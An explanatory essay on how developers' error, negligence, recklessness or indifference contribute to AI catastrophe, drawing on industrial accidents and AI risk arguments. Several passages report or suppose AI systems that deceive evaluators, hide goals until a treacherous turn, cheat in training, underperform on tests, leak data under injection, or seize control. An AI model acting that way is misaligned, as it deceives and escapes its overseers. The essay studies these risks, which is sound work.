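# Negligence and indifference, rather than honest error, as causes of AI catastrophe

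## Error, negligence and indifference, and where they enter an AI catastrophe

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) use the word "catastrophe" for harm on the scale of a whole society, including human extinction. Most of their explanations of how one could happen concern the technology, such as a system that has goals nobody meant to give it or that helps someone carry out an attack. A company can also know of a danger and carry on, or never look for one it should have found, though researchers usually describe developers as careful professionals facing a very hard problem. How large the risk is, and what would reduce it, may depend on which kind of developer builds the system.

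The common categories of AI risk do little to distinguish negligence and indifference from honest error. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks into misuse, in which people use AI to do harm on purpose; misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers did not intend; and systemic risk, which arises from many actors and systems together. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, a database of more than 1,700 risks, classifies harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if it was unexpected. Harm caused by a careful developer is therefore grouped with harm caused by a careless one if neither expected it. Discussions of risk also often overlook inappropriate deployments and the actions of well-intentioned developers, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), written by participants in the Columbia Convening,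 a meeting on openness and safety in AI.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the AI researcher Krueger (2023) complained that "accident" makes a catastrophe sound unpredictable when the risk was obvious and people failed to take it seriously. Steven Byrnes replied that people often get blamed for accidents, as they did after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, so the word need only mean that nobody wanted the outcome. Rob Bensinger, also replying to Krueger, worried that researchers who hear about "recklessness risk" will search their own minds, find no reckless feelings and decide that the danger is low, and that everyone will argue about psychology instead of the AI. Byrnes's point is mostly about wording, but Bensinger's is a good reason to define carelessness by what people did and could have known, and to leave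 their feelings out of it as far as possible.

### Four kinds of conduct

Four questions mostly distinguish error, negligence and indifference. Could the people responsible have foreseen the harm? Did they fail to take a reasonable precaution that was available? Did any of them know of the danger? Did they accept the harm in order to get what they wanted?

An honest error is a harmful mistake made despite reasonable care. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, whether or not anyone noticed the danger. According to Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, American courts judge negligence by the likelihood and severity of the harm and the burden of the precautions. Recklessness means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk. A creator shows willful indifference when it pursues profit or influence without concern for the harm its technology does.

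| Conduct | Foreseeable harm? | Reasonable precaution left out? | Danger known? | Harm accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | No |
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Recklessness | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, they hope to escape it |
| Willful indifference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The legal versions of these terms overlap. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a negligent person "should be aware" of a risk that a reckless person "consciously disregards", and proof of recklessness is enough where a crime requires only negligence. The Code also requires a gross departure from reasonable conduct, but civil negligence does not. The civil sense is more useful for asking what causes disasters, since a modest lapse can have enormous consequences.

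Legal philosophers disagree about whether knowing of a danger matters more than accepting it. Antony Duff thinks acceptance matters more. On his view, a reckless person treats the risk as worth taking, while a merely negligent one would be pained to discover it. He thinks people can even be reckless about a risk they never noticed, if their failure to notice shows how little they care about other people's lives. Greenberg, in *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction*, replies that accepting a risk is a way of responding to a fact, and nobody can respond to a fact without being aware of it.

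An AI developer might never look for dangers because it does not much care what it would find. Greenberg would call this negligence, and Duff may well call it recklessness. The *Model Penal Code* offers a partial solution, because it treats people as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability of it and do not actually believe otherwise. By that standard, a company already knows about a danger if it cancels a test because it is fairly sure the result would be bad.

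The question about precautions may be the hardest to answer for AI, because a company can always hold a system back. Suppose a company uses the best methods of its day, cannot show that its system is safe, and releases it. People who think a company should hold back any system it cannot show to be safe will call the release negligent, while others will call it an honest error.

### Errors and violations

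Safety researchers reached similar distinctions by studying what workers did before disasters. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant led the psychologist James Reason to separate errors from violations. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) defines an error as an action or decision that the person did not intend. This includes both pressing the wrong button and doing the wrong thing while believing it is right. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure.

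The Chernobyl disaster involved both errors and deliberate violations. The planners of an experiment made mistakes, and an operator's slip let the reactor's power fall too low. The operators then deliberately shut down one safety system after another to finish the experiment, which tested a device for keeping the cooling pumps running in a power cut. As Reason explains in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, they would surely not have done this if they had believed it would end in disaster. He describes most violations as "deliberate but non-malevolent" and treats sabotage as a separate category.

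Routine violations are habitual. They are common where cutting a corner saves effort and the workplace rarely punishes it or rewards anyone for following the rule. Reason compares them to the muddy tracks that people wear across a park when the paved paths take too long. HSA's *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, calls a violation routine when breaking the rule has become a normal way of working. When a whole organization comes to see its departures from safety standards as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong, sociologists call it the normalization of deviance. By the four questions, most routine violations of a sound safety rule are negligence, and they become recklessness once the people involved understand the danger behind the rule. They are not malice, because nobody wants the harm, or honest error, because the person knows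 the rule and chooses to break it. Regulators classify such acts differently. NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, from Australia's offshore energy regulator, counts well-meant violations as a form of human error, while HSE keeps errors and violations separate.

Breaking a rule is evidence of carelessness but doesn't prove it, because the rule may be unsound. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in 1988, the emergency procedure was for workers to gather in the accommodation area, and most of those who followed it died there. A group of divers ignored it, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and survived.

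Reason also reports a study of rule-breaking among 182 operators on a North Sea platform. Four factors, including whether workers saw a better way to do the job and how well managers had planned it, accounted for 64 percent of the variation in rule-breaking. Supervision and punishment accounted for 20 percent on their own, and adding them to the other four raised the total only to 67 percent. The 64 percent probably overstates how well the four factors explain rule-breaking, since one of them was the workers' own estimate of how likely they were to break a rule, which is close to what the study was trying to predict. Still, the result is evidence against the view that people break rules simply because the threat of punishment is too weak.

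The person who breaks a rule is often not the one who made the breach likely. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized. Only two officers were available to supervise three widely spaced operations, and the captain had no direct way of knowing whether the doors were shut. Management had turned down a request for warning lights on the bridge because of the expense, though the lights later fitted to the company's other ferries cost a few hundred pounds per ship.

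Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, calls such decisions latent failures, which lie dormant until some local trigger exposes them. An industry analysis of 180 events at nuclear plants found 387 root causes, and operators had initiated only about 8 percent of them. Most of the others lay in maintenance or in decisions by managers and the wider organization. According to Reason, managers decide as they do because money spent on production brings fairly certain results and quick, pleasant feedback, while money spent on safety mostly buys the absence of events, which is hard to notice.

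### The steps of a catastrophe

An AI catastrophe, like these accidents, requires several things to go wrong in turn. Developers build a capable system that is misaligned or open to misuse, someone uses it, safeguards fail, and people correct the problem too late.

A developer's conduct can change every one of these steps, some more than others. At the start, the developer chooses which abilities to pursue and how fast. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists deception, weapons development and attacks on computer systems among the abilities that most raise the potential for mass harm. Some of these can appear without anyone having sought them, so a careful developer also checks for them during training.

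Misalignment probably leaves the most room for honest error. A system may learn to score well on the measure its trainers use without doing what they wanted ("reward hacking"), or learn a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere ("goal misgeneralization"). Either can happen to a diligent team as well as to one that skipped the known checks. How open a system is to misuse depends on more ordinary choices, such as who gets access and how well the company guards the system against theft.

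Conduct matters most clearly when someone decides to put the system to use, inside or outside the company, because that person may have good evidence that it is safe, thin evidence or none. Conduct also matters for safeguards such as monitoring, limits on what the system can reach, and a means of shutting it off. A very capable system might defeat good safeguards, but it is also possible that nobody built any, or that somebody switched them off to get a job done, as the operators did at Chernobyl.

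The last step is correcting a failure in time. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, and people were able to step in and undo the damage. Critch and Russell (2023) warn in *TASRA* that this might not always be possible as AI grows more powerful. A timely correction is more likely if the developer keeps good records, reports trouble early and retains the ability to withdraw the system.

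The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave primary responsibility for most risks both to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### Sorting risks by accountability

Critch and Russell use the flash crash as their example of one of six types of risk. Their taxonomy sorts harms to society by whose actions led to them and whether those actions were deliberate, using a series of yes-or-no questions modeled on safety engineers' fault trees. If no single group is accountable for the technology, the type is diffusion of responsibility. If one group is accountable but expected no major effect on society, the harm was "bigger than expected", as when a research prototype leaks. If the group expected a major effect but no substantial risk, the harm was "worse than expected". If it expected a substantial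 risk but intended no harm, the type is willful indifference. Intended harm is criminal or state weaponization, depending on who created the AI.

So "worse than expected" and willful indifference differ in what the creators expected. *TASRA* illustrates the first with a hypothetical email assistant that suggests replies and learns from users' approval. Users approve more often when the assistant makes them nervous about the other person, so it leads a large part of the population to distrust one another, and nobody notices the pattern for years. In a case of willful indifference, employees have raised the alarm, but the company doesn't change because the business is too profitable.

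The distinction is useful, but it does not separate all four kinds of conduct. The makers of the email assistant later wish they had asked users how they felt about their email. Asking would have been easy, and a company that trains a product on users' approval might well have foreseen the need. Their failure could be negligence as easily as honest error, and the taxonomy puts both under "worse than expected".

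The tree has a similar problem on the other side of the line. In 2023, leading AI executives signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone who signed it sincerely and kept building AI expected a substantial risk. Read strictly, the tree then leads to willful indifference even for a developer who worries constantly and takes every precaution it can find. We need the further questions, about precautions and acceptance, to distinguish that developer from one who does not care.

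### One skipped test

Suppose a company plans to release a model that can run electricity networks. The release plan includes a two-week test of whether the model stops when told to, but the company never runs the test. Months later, the model is running several regional grids and does not stop when told to. The resulting blackout kills thousands of people.

In a case of honest error, the testing software might fail in a way nobody had seen before and produce a full, plausible report of a test that had not run. Two engineers would check the report independently, as good practice requires, and find nothing wrong.

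Suppose instead that the team dropped the test to meet a deadline, as it had for the previous three models, all of which behaved well. Nobody asked what the test was for. Everyone in the field knew of the danger in general terms and the test would have taken only two weeks, so skipping it was negligence, and by now also a routine violation.

The chief executive would have been reckless if an engineer had warned that an early version of the model sometimes carried on after a stop instruction, and the chief executive had believed the warning, thought trouble was unlikely before the next update, and released the model ahead of a rival. A willfully indifferent chief executive would have read the same warning, concluded that a fatal blackout was likely sooner or later, noted that the grid operators would take most of the blame, and approved the release anyway.

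The model, the missing test and the deaths are the same in every case, so an engineer who examined only the failed system could not tell the cases apart. An investigator would need the company's emails, its testing records for earlier models and some knowledge of what its competitors do. The investigator might then find more than one kind of conduct at the same company, such as a negligent team under a reckless executive.

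Writers on AI risk, industrial accidents and regulation disagree about which kind of conduct matters most. Some argue that even careful developers would fail, because the technical problem is too hard. Others think most of the risk comes from developers skipping precautions they could take. Researchers who study organizations describe a drift into danger in which nobody does anything their colleagues would call wrong. Harsher critics hold that developers foresee the harm and accept it for profit or influence. Optimists expect markets, courts and regulators to make companies careful enough, whatever the companies prefer.

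## The view that even careful developers would fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known defenders of the view that even careful developers would fail. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for two decades. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that anyone using methods like today's would cause a catastrophe by building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every kind of intellectual work. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an essay mainly by Rob Bensinger, makes the same case and adds that it makes no difference whether a company or an army builds the system. According to the essay, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene forcefully and soon.

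### Why they expect failure

The argument begins with the fact that nobody writes the rules a finished AI system follows. Engineers write a learning algorithm and choose the data, and training then adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has compared the engineers' work to designing the principle of evolution. The resulting networks are good at their tasks, but the engineers don't really understand how the networks work.

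MIRI concludes that developers cannot install a chosen goal in such a system. They can only reward behavior they observe, and many different goals could produce the same behavior. Its main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left descendants, but people did not come to care about leaving as many descendants as possible. They came to like things such as sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed. MIRI expects the same kind of goal misgeneralization in an AI once it has more options than it had in training. Human evolution is a single case, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it would. Training is also much less haphazard than natural selection. MIRI accepts this, but thinks both processes tend to settle on the first simple solution that works well enough.

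A wrong goal would be less dangerous if developers could find it before it did harm. They could look inside the system, but researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks say they are still far from understanding them. MIRI also doubts that there is a separate "bad" part to find, because the persistence that makes a system useful on long projects would also make it work around people who got in its way. Training a system to stop having thoughts that look dangerous may only teach it to hide them.

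Developers could instead watch how the system behaves, but a system with the wrong goal has a reason to behave well while people can still correct it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this the "treacherous turn", in which an AI that is not yet powerful enough to carry out its plan might hide it until nobody can resist. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to follow secret instructions, and the model kept them secret during evaluations. The experiment is good evidence that tests can miss a hidden goal, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training would create one, because the researchers put the instructions there themselves.

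The last part of the argument is that developers get only one try at the test that matters. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before an AI could kill everyone, when people can notice mistakes and fix them, from the time after, when a superintelligence "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Safe experiments are possible only in the first period, but their results have to hold in the second. The book's online supplement, which a commenter quotes at length under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, compares this to deciding whether a co-worker named Bob would make a trustworthy dictator. You could make Bob the pretend dictator of a small town and see whether he abused his power. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still throw him out, so his good conduct would tell you little about what he would do with an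 army.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, illustrates this view with space probes. The engineers of Viking 1, which landed on Mars in the 1970s, knew that nobody could repair it in person, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help its aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. The engineers had planned for errors, but this one destroyed their means of correcting them. Yudkowsky expects the same difficulty with any plan to fix an artificial superintelligence (ASI) after switching it on.

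### The part that care plays

Yudkowsky uses NASA as an example because its engineers were careful. In 1993, NASA lost contact with its $813 million Mars Observer three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, knew the relevant physics almost exactly and had years to prepare, but it could not reproduce 11 months of zero gravity in tests on Earth. If Yudkowsky's account is right, this was probably an honest error. He then argues that AI developers know far less about their systems than NASA knew about its probe, and take the work less seriously.

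The argument therefore assumes that developers are diligent, which makes its conclusion stronger. If careful people would fail, careless people would too, so the argument does not depend on showing that any company is careless. Yudkowsky and Soares say this almost outright in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another part of the online supplement. They write that "even in the best-case scenario, where earnest people are trying hard", the field has not shown that it can tell good plans from bad ones. MIRI makes a similar concession about money, saying that even a well-funded crash program would probably fail, because whoever ran it would have to identify the few people able to recognize a safe plan among many with strong incentives to oversell their own, and be willing to reject every proposal if none was good enough.

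They assume a diligent developer for the sake of argument, but do not expect anyone to be this careful. Lawfare's December 2025 review of the book quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 prediction that humanity would not solve the problem "or even try very hard".

Bostrom's assumptions about developers are less clear. The treacherous turn is his reply to people who think that developers could test an AI before trusting it, so it concerns developers who at least run tests. The argument doesn't require them to be careless, or especially careful in other ways. But Bostrom has more hope for careful preparation than Yudkowsky and Soares do. According to *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review in the magazine *Reason*, he wants developers to work out how to control an AI before they turn it on, because it will resist later attempts to change its goals. In a 2016 Financial Times interview,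 he said it would be a tragedy if nobody ever developed superintelligence, and described his aim as helping the transition go smoothly. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that there is only one chance, but he thinks people can prepare for it, so a developer's failure to prepare could decide whether the outcome is success or disaster.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, negligence has much less effect on the outcome. If a careful team would fail 95 times out of 100, carelessness could add at most five percentage points to the risk. The company in the earlier example skipped a two-week test of whether its model would stop when told to. If the model had been a superintelligence with something to hide, it would have passed, so running the test would not have helped. Negligence would still affect how much we blame the company, and it might bring the disaster forward. A delay could matter a good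 deal if people used the extra years well, since MIRI thinks that learning to give a superintelligence the right goals may take several generations of researchers.

Being careful, however, includes knowing when to stop. Yudkowsky imagines asking an aerospace engineer to make a highly contagious virus that reverses aging, using the same methods that get probes to Mars. The engineer would refuse, because those methods start from a design that ought to work for well-understood reasons, and no such design exists for the virus. Yudkowsky considers knowing when to refuse the most basic skill of a good engineer in a dangerous field. He thinks that anyone with this skill would refuse to build a superintelligence today, and that the way AI companies' chief executives are selected has filtered out people who understand this.

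In this argument, developers may be careful about how they build a superintelligence, but not about whether to build one. A developer who was careful about both would stop, and so would not cause a catastrophe. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, everyone who goes ahead is at least negligent, and reckless if they understand the risk. Their technical argument does not assume that any developer is careless, but the disaster they predict happens only if at least one developer goes ahead when it should have stopped. One company's restraint would not prevent this because, as MIRI points out, less cautious projects can continue after a cautious one halts. MIRI therefore wants an international ban rather than just asking companies to be more careful.

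### Companies that might fumble an easier problem

Yudkowsky and Soares also make a separate claim about today's AI companies. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, also from the online supplement, they write that even if building a safe superintelligence were barely possible with current technology, "it seems almost unavoidable that an AI company would fumble anyway". This claim is about negligence, and it matters most if their main argument is wrong. Someone who thinks the technical problem is solvable could still expect a catastrophe because the companies are not competent or serious enough to solve it.

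Yudkowsky and Soares draw on both history and conjecture. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence, then disbanded it ten months later after a wave of resignations. Jan Leike, who had led the team, said the company was cutting corners on safety. In 2025 OpenAI released tools that let ChatGPT work with users' email, and outsiders quickly found ways to make it leak private messages. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a future they find all too plausible, in which a young AI keeps telling its operators that it will betray them when it grows up. The company decides that alarmist writing has contaminated the training data, and trains the AI to stop making such statements.

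Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to banks, many of which still require short, unmemorable passwords full of symbols, although the person who wrote the official guidance behind this practice apologized for it in 2017. The comparison shows that a large organization can employ experts and still ignore what experts know, but it applies less clearly to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suggest that banks neglect passwords because passwords have little effect on profits, whereas an AI company has a commercial reason to make its product follow instructions. That reason may not extend to rare or distant dangers, which customers never see.

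Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the most reckless companies would be too incompetent to build dangerous AI. They argue that cutting corners is often a competitive advantage, and that Volkswagen and Boeing remained giants of their industries after their emissions and safety scandals. They also point to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which won a US Defense Department contract in July 2025 while a version of its chatbot was calling itself Hitler. Their argument seems right as far as it goes. A company can be good at making systems more capable and bad at making them safe, because the two jobs take different skills and customers mostly pay for the first.

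Yudkowsky and Soares consider even the more cautious companies reckless. Anthropic has a reputation for safety, but they say it has changed its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it could not meet them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. In most industries, nobody would praise the restraint of a company whose chief executive thought this. Taking such a risk is reckless only if it is unjustified, and a company might argue that others will build the technology anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a company that believed this should be begging world leaders to stop the race.

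### Safety plans without numbers

In April 2025, three MIRI staff members, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, made a more detailed criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, writing for themselves rather than for MIRI. They examined the published safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated from December 2023 to March 2025. Such plans typically list dangerous abilities, tests for them, and the protections the company will add if a model has those abilities.

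Collman and colleagues' main complaint was that none of the plans included a way to estimate the total risk or a limit on how much risk the company would accept once its protections were in place. The companies listed the dangers they could foresee and guarded against them. The oil industry also tracks known risks, but it investigates accidents and near misses partly to find risks it had overlooked. NASA often publishes its estimated odds of catastrophic failure, along with the level of risk at which it would halt. Collman and colleagues thought the AI companies were treating any danger missing from their lists as small enough to ignore.

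They also objected to how the companies used tests. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but not finding one does not prove that the model lacks it, since the testers may not have asked in the right way or the model may have underperformed on purpose. They took sentences from the plans and added the missing caveats. Where Google DeepMind described protections for models "reaching" a dangerous level, they added that these were models the company had *assessed* as reaching it.

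They found that Anthropic had promised to pause development of a model if it could not provide the protections the model required, but had removed an earlier promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. They also found that OpenAI's plan allowed it to keep developing models that it still rated as "high" risk after adding protections.

Collman and colleagues accept that any number a company gave for an unprecedented danger would be a guess, but say that outsiders can criticize a published guess and the company can then improve it. They expect an honest estimate to be so high that the company would have to stop or explain in public why it was continuing. They do not expect better paperwork to make superintelligence safe, so here too care is mainly useful for helping a developer recognize when to give up.

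They suspected that competition had discouraged the companies from making such estimates, but could "only guess" at the mixture of honest mistakes, habit, motivated reasoning and cynicism inside them. Readers cannot determine this from the plans alone, because a company that never thought of estimating the total risk could publish the same document as one that was afraid of the answer.

### Whether weaker systems offer practice

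Many safety researchers reject the idea that there is only one try. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book in Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier objects that much of its argument dates from before 2008 and that many researchers have since reached different views. She argues that if AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes this line and disputes it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wrote the "non-review", complains that Yudkowsky and Soares describe nuclear and space accidents but leave out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came home. Yudkowsky's later examples have a similar problem. Viking 1 worked on Mars for six years before the fatal update, so its engineers also succeeded at something very hard that they could not go back and repair.

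In the discussion under Barak's post, an alignment researcher revises the story of Bob, arguing that companies will employ many generations of Bobs, first as interns, then as managers, and perhaps one day as mayors, rather than promote one Bob straight from a small town to a dictatorship. Disaster would come as a surprise only if every Bob hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks people would far more likely see growing failures along the way. They might explain those failures away and still end in catastrophe, but then humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

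Yudkowsky answers that gradual progress does not remove the gap. Mars Observer traveled to Mars continuously, and NASA still lost it. However many AIs came before, there will be a first time that an AI could really seize power, and no earlier test can reproduce that situation, because the AI would have to believe that it could win. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems, as NASA learned from its earlier probes, but he does not think they will learn enough.

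Yudkowsky's critics fairly reply that some differences don't matter. In a discussion of his 2026 essay, one of them says that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. We can't tell how likely our methods are to fail in the dangerous situation just from knowing that it will be new. Sam Marks, a safety researcher who joined the discussion, calls this a quantitative disagreement that the essay does little to settle. He accepts that there will be critical tries, perhaps several as AI improves, and thinks that preparation with weaker systems can substantially lower the chance of disaster at each one. He says the value of this preparation depends on how much time people have, how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones, and whether people prioritize the work and do it well.

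That last condition is a matter of care, so how much negligence matters depends largely on which side is right about second chances. A diligent company and a sloppy one will probably both fail if lessons from weak systems hardly carry over to strong ones. But if the lessons carry over fairly well, a company that ignores its early failures loses its best protection. Care could also matter little if the problem turned out to be easy, and Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, has argued that even careless developers might avoid disaster.

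Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that early failures do not help people who cannot interpret them. Their example, in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, is *Titan*, a submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. OceanGate, which owned *Titan*, fitted its carbon-fiber hull with sensors meant to give warning before the hull failed. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. *Titan* made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are in the same position, taking measurements without a theory for identifying which readings are dangerous.

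But the *Titan* story is at least as good an example of recklessness. In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, told senior managers that repeated dives could damage the hull and that the sensors might give only milliseconds of warning. He refused to approve crewed tests until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, and the company fired him. Two months later, outside experts wrote to warn of a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that experts guessed the technical problems in advance, and argue that nobody understands AI well enough to do the same. If they are right, the AI industry could fail even if every company employed someone like Lochridge. OceanGate, however, could have avoided *Titan*'s last dive without a better theory of carbon fiber, by listening to the people who had already told it to stop.

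## The view that most of the risk lies in precautions left out

Other researchers think a careful developer would have a good chance of building powerful AI without disaster, but they expect real developers to be much less careful. In their view, most of the danger comes from leaving out precautions that somebody already knows about or could discover with reasonable effort. They expect some companies to leave these out because they are in a hurry, and others because they do not take the danger seriously. They can accept much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about how AI goes wrong, and disagree mainly about how much of it developers could prevent.

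Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) gives an example of such a precaution. Researchers at Anthropic told a version of the company's model, Claude, not to cheat, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. The model cheated, decided it must be a "bad person" and took up other destructive behavior. The researchers solved the problem by instead asking the model to cheat whenever it got the chance, because this would help them understand the training tasks. The model could then cheat without coming to see itself as bad. Changing the instruction took almost no effort, but a company that had never looked for the problem would not have known the change was needed.

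Amodei suspects that training contains a vast number of similar traps, and that some may become evident only when it is too late. Even a diligent company could miss those. The share of the risk that comes from omitted precautions therefore depends on how many of the traps a company could find in time if it looked.

Holden Karnofsky is fairly optimistic about what precautions can achieve. He joined Anthropic in 2025, and his wife is its president and a co-founder, so he has a large financial stake in the company. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he listed 39 projects he would like people to take on, including filters to stop users from tricking a model into breaking its safety rules and security measures to stop anyone from planting a secret loyalty in a model during training. Researchers use "safety tax"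 to mean the money, time or performance a company gives up for such precautions. Karnofsky thinks a very small tax can bring "very big safety benefits". But when the interviewer asked him to rate how well humanity was handling AI from 0 to 10, he put it close to 0.

Karnofsky also thinks too many AI companies do not want to slow down at all, because they do not believe in the risks or perhaps do not care. He disagrees with the common explanation that every company would like to slow down but would lose too much by doing so alone. If everyone who shared his worries left the industry, he says, progress would slow only slightly. That belief is convenient for someone who works at an AI company, but it could still be true. If all companies had to take a precaution, those that are merely rushed might comply, but unwilling ones would look for a way around it.

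### What four arguments assume about care

Some of the best-known arguments about AI risk are less clear than they seem about how careful the developers are. Ajeya Cotra states her assumptions most openly, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She uses "takeover" to mean a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems. She imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research, using human ratings of its work on many kinds of task.

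As Alex improves, it comes to understand how its training works and how the people who score it think. Those people sometimes give higher scores to work that deceives them, so training pushes Alex to always appear honest and to deceive people when that raises its score. Magma removes every kind of bad behavior its tests can find, then sets many copies of Alex to work on research that soon becomes too fast and complicated for people to follow. Cotra argues that, at that point, taking control is the best way for Alex to get almost anything it might want, much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

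Cotra concludes that a takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold. The first is that this kind of training can produce AI powerful enough to transform science. The second, "racing forward", is that companies keep building more powerful models without pausing before the models could defeat humanity. The third, "naive safety effort", is that companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday use but take only basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

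Magma wants Alex to be honest and law-abiding and checks this before release, so it is not indifferent to safety. It does not try less familiar methods, such as giving Alex feedback on its internal reasoning as well as its behavior, or using AI to help people check work they could not check alone. Nobody had shown that these methods would be enough, so by the definitions used earlier it is debatable whether Magma is negligent for leaving them out. But Magma could also have paused, and a company that knew about the danger and did not pause would be harder to excuse.

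Cotra says she adopted the assumptions about racing and safety as a starting point, not because she believed them. She wanted to know what would happen without special precautions before asking what precautions could achieve. She therefore estimates the danger from a company that does little to prevent takeover, and her conclusion applies much less to a diligent one. She did warn that the assumption about naive safety could turn out to be "effectively accurate" if companies raced, and she was less hopeful than many of her colleagues that they would stop in time. Karnofsky similarly argues in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* that today's methods would probably lead to disaster without specific countermeasures, even if the developers had good intentions.

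Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, does not assume any particular level of care. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans and understand the value of having power over people.
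2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that are still "superficially attractive to deploy".
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great harm, on the order of a trillion dollars' worth of damage.
5. This will grow until people have permanently lost power to AI.
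6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of the six premises assuming that the earlier ones are true, then multiplied these to get an overall probability of about 5 percent. He raised this estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

The third and fourth premises matter only if somebody deploys a system that looks better than it is. A diligent company might do this because the system had passed every good test, which would be an honest error, while a negligent company might do it because nobody had tested the system thoroughly. Carlsmith's premises cover both cases, and his total risk estimate does not show how much of the risk comes from each.

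Carlsmith's second premise gives a reason to expect some carelessness. Incentives to deploy a system are also incentives to leave out precautions that delay it or make it less useful. He discusses several such precautions. One is to build an AI that is very good at one kind of science but bad at hacking, persuasion and military strategy. He thinks it would be much less dangerous than a general system and about as useful for curing cancer. But a general system is often more convenient, just as it is easier to have one personal assistant than separate ones for email and travel. Another precaution is to give an AI only short-term goals, which would leave it less reason to scheme. However, customers will probably want AI to run factories and companies, which are long-term tasks.

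Carlsmith expects strong pressure to make the most advanced systems more capable, which could make obsolete any precaution that depends on limiting their abilities. A company can also build and sell a system without understanding how it works. He writes that making a technology safe as well as useful generally takes extra effort, so it is easier to build a plane that flies than one that flies safely in many conditions. People often reach adequate safety standards eventually, but usually after some crashes. On this part of his argument, negligence is likely, but catastrophe could happen without it, because he also thinks that people may struggle to understand AI much more capable than they are, however hard they try.

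Karnofsky has written two accounts of how people might avoid an AI catastrophe, one with fairly gradual progress and one with a sudden jump. Both depend heavily on care, because a leading AI company and an organization that sets standards and monitors AI projects have to make many good choices. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* describes some of the company's work. The company would constantly test whether its attempts to give its AI the right goals were succeeding, and would search for security holes and ways of manipulating staff that a misaligned AI could use to escape.

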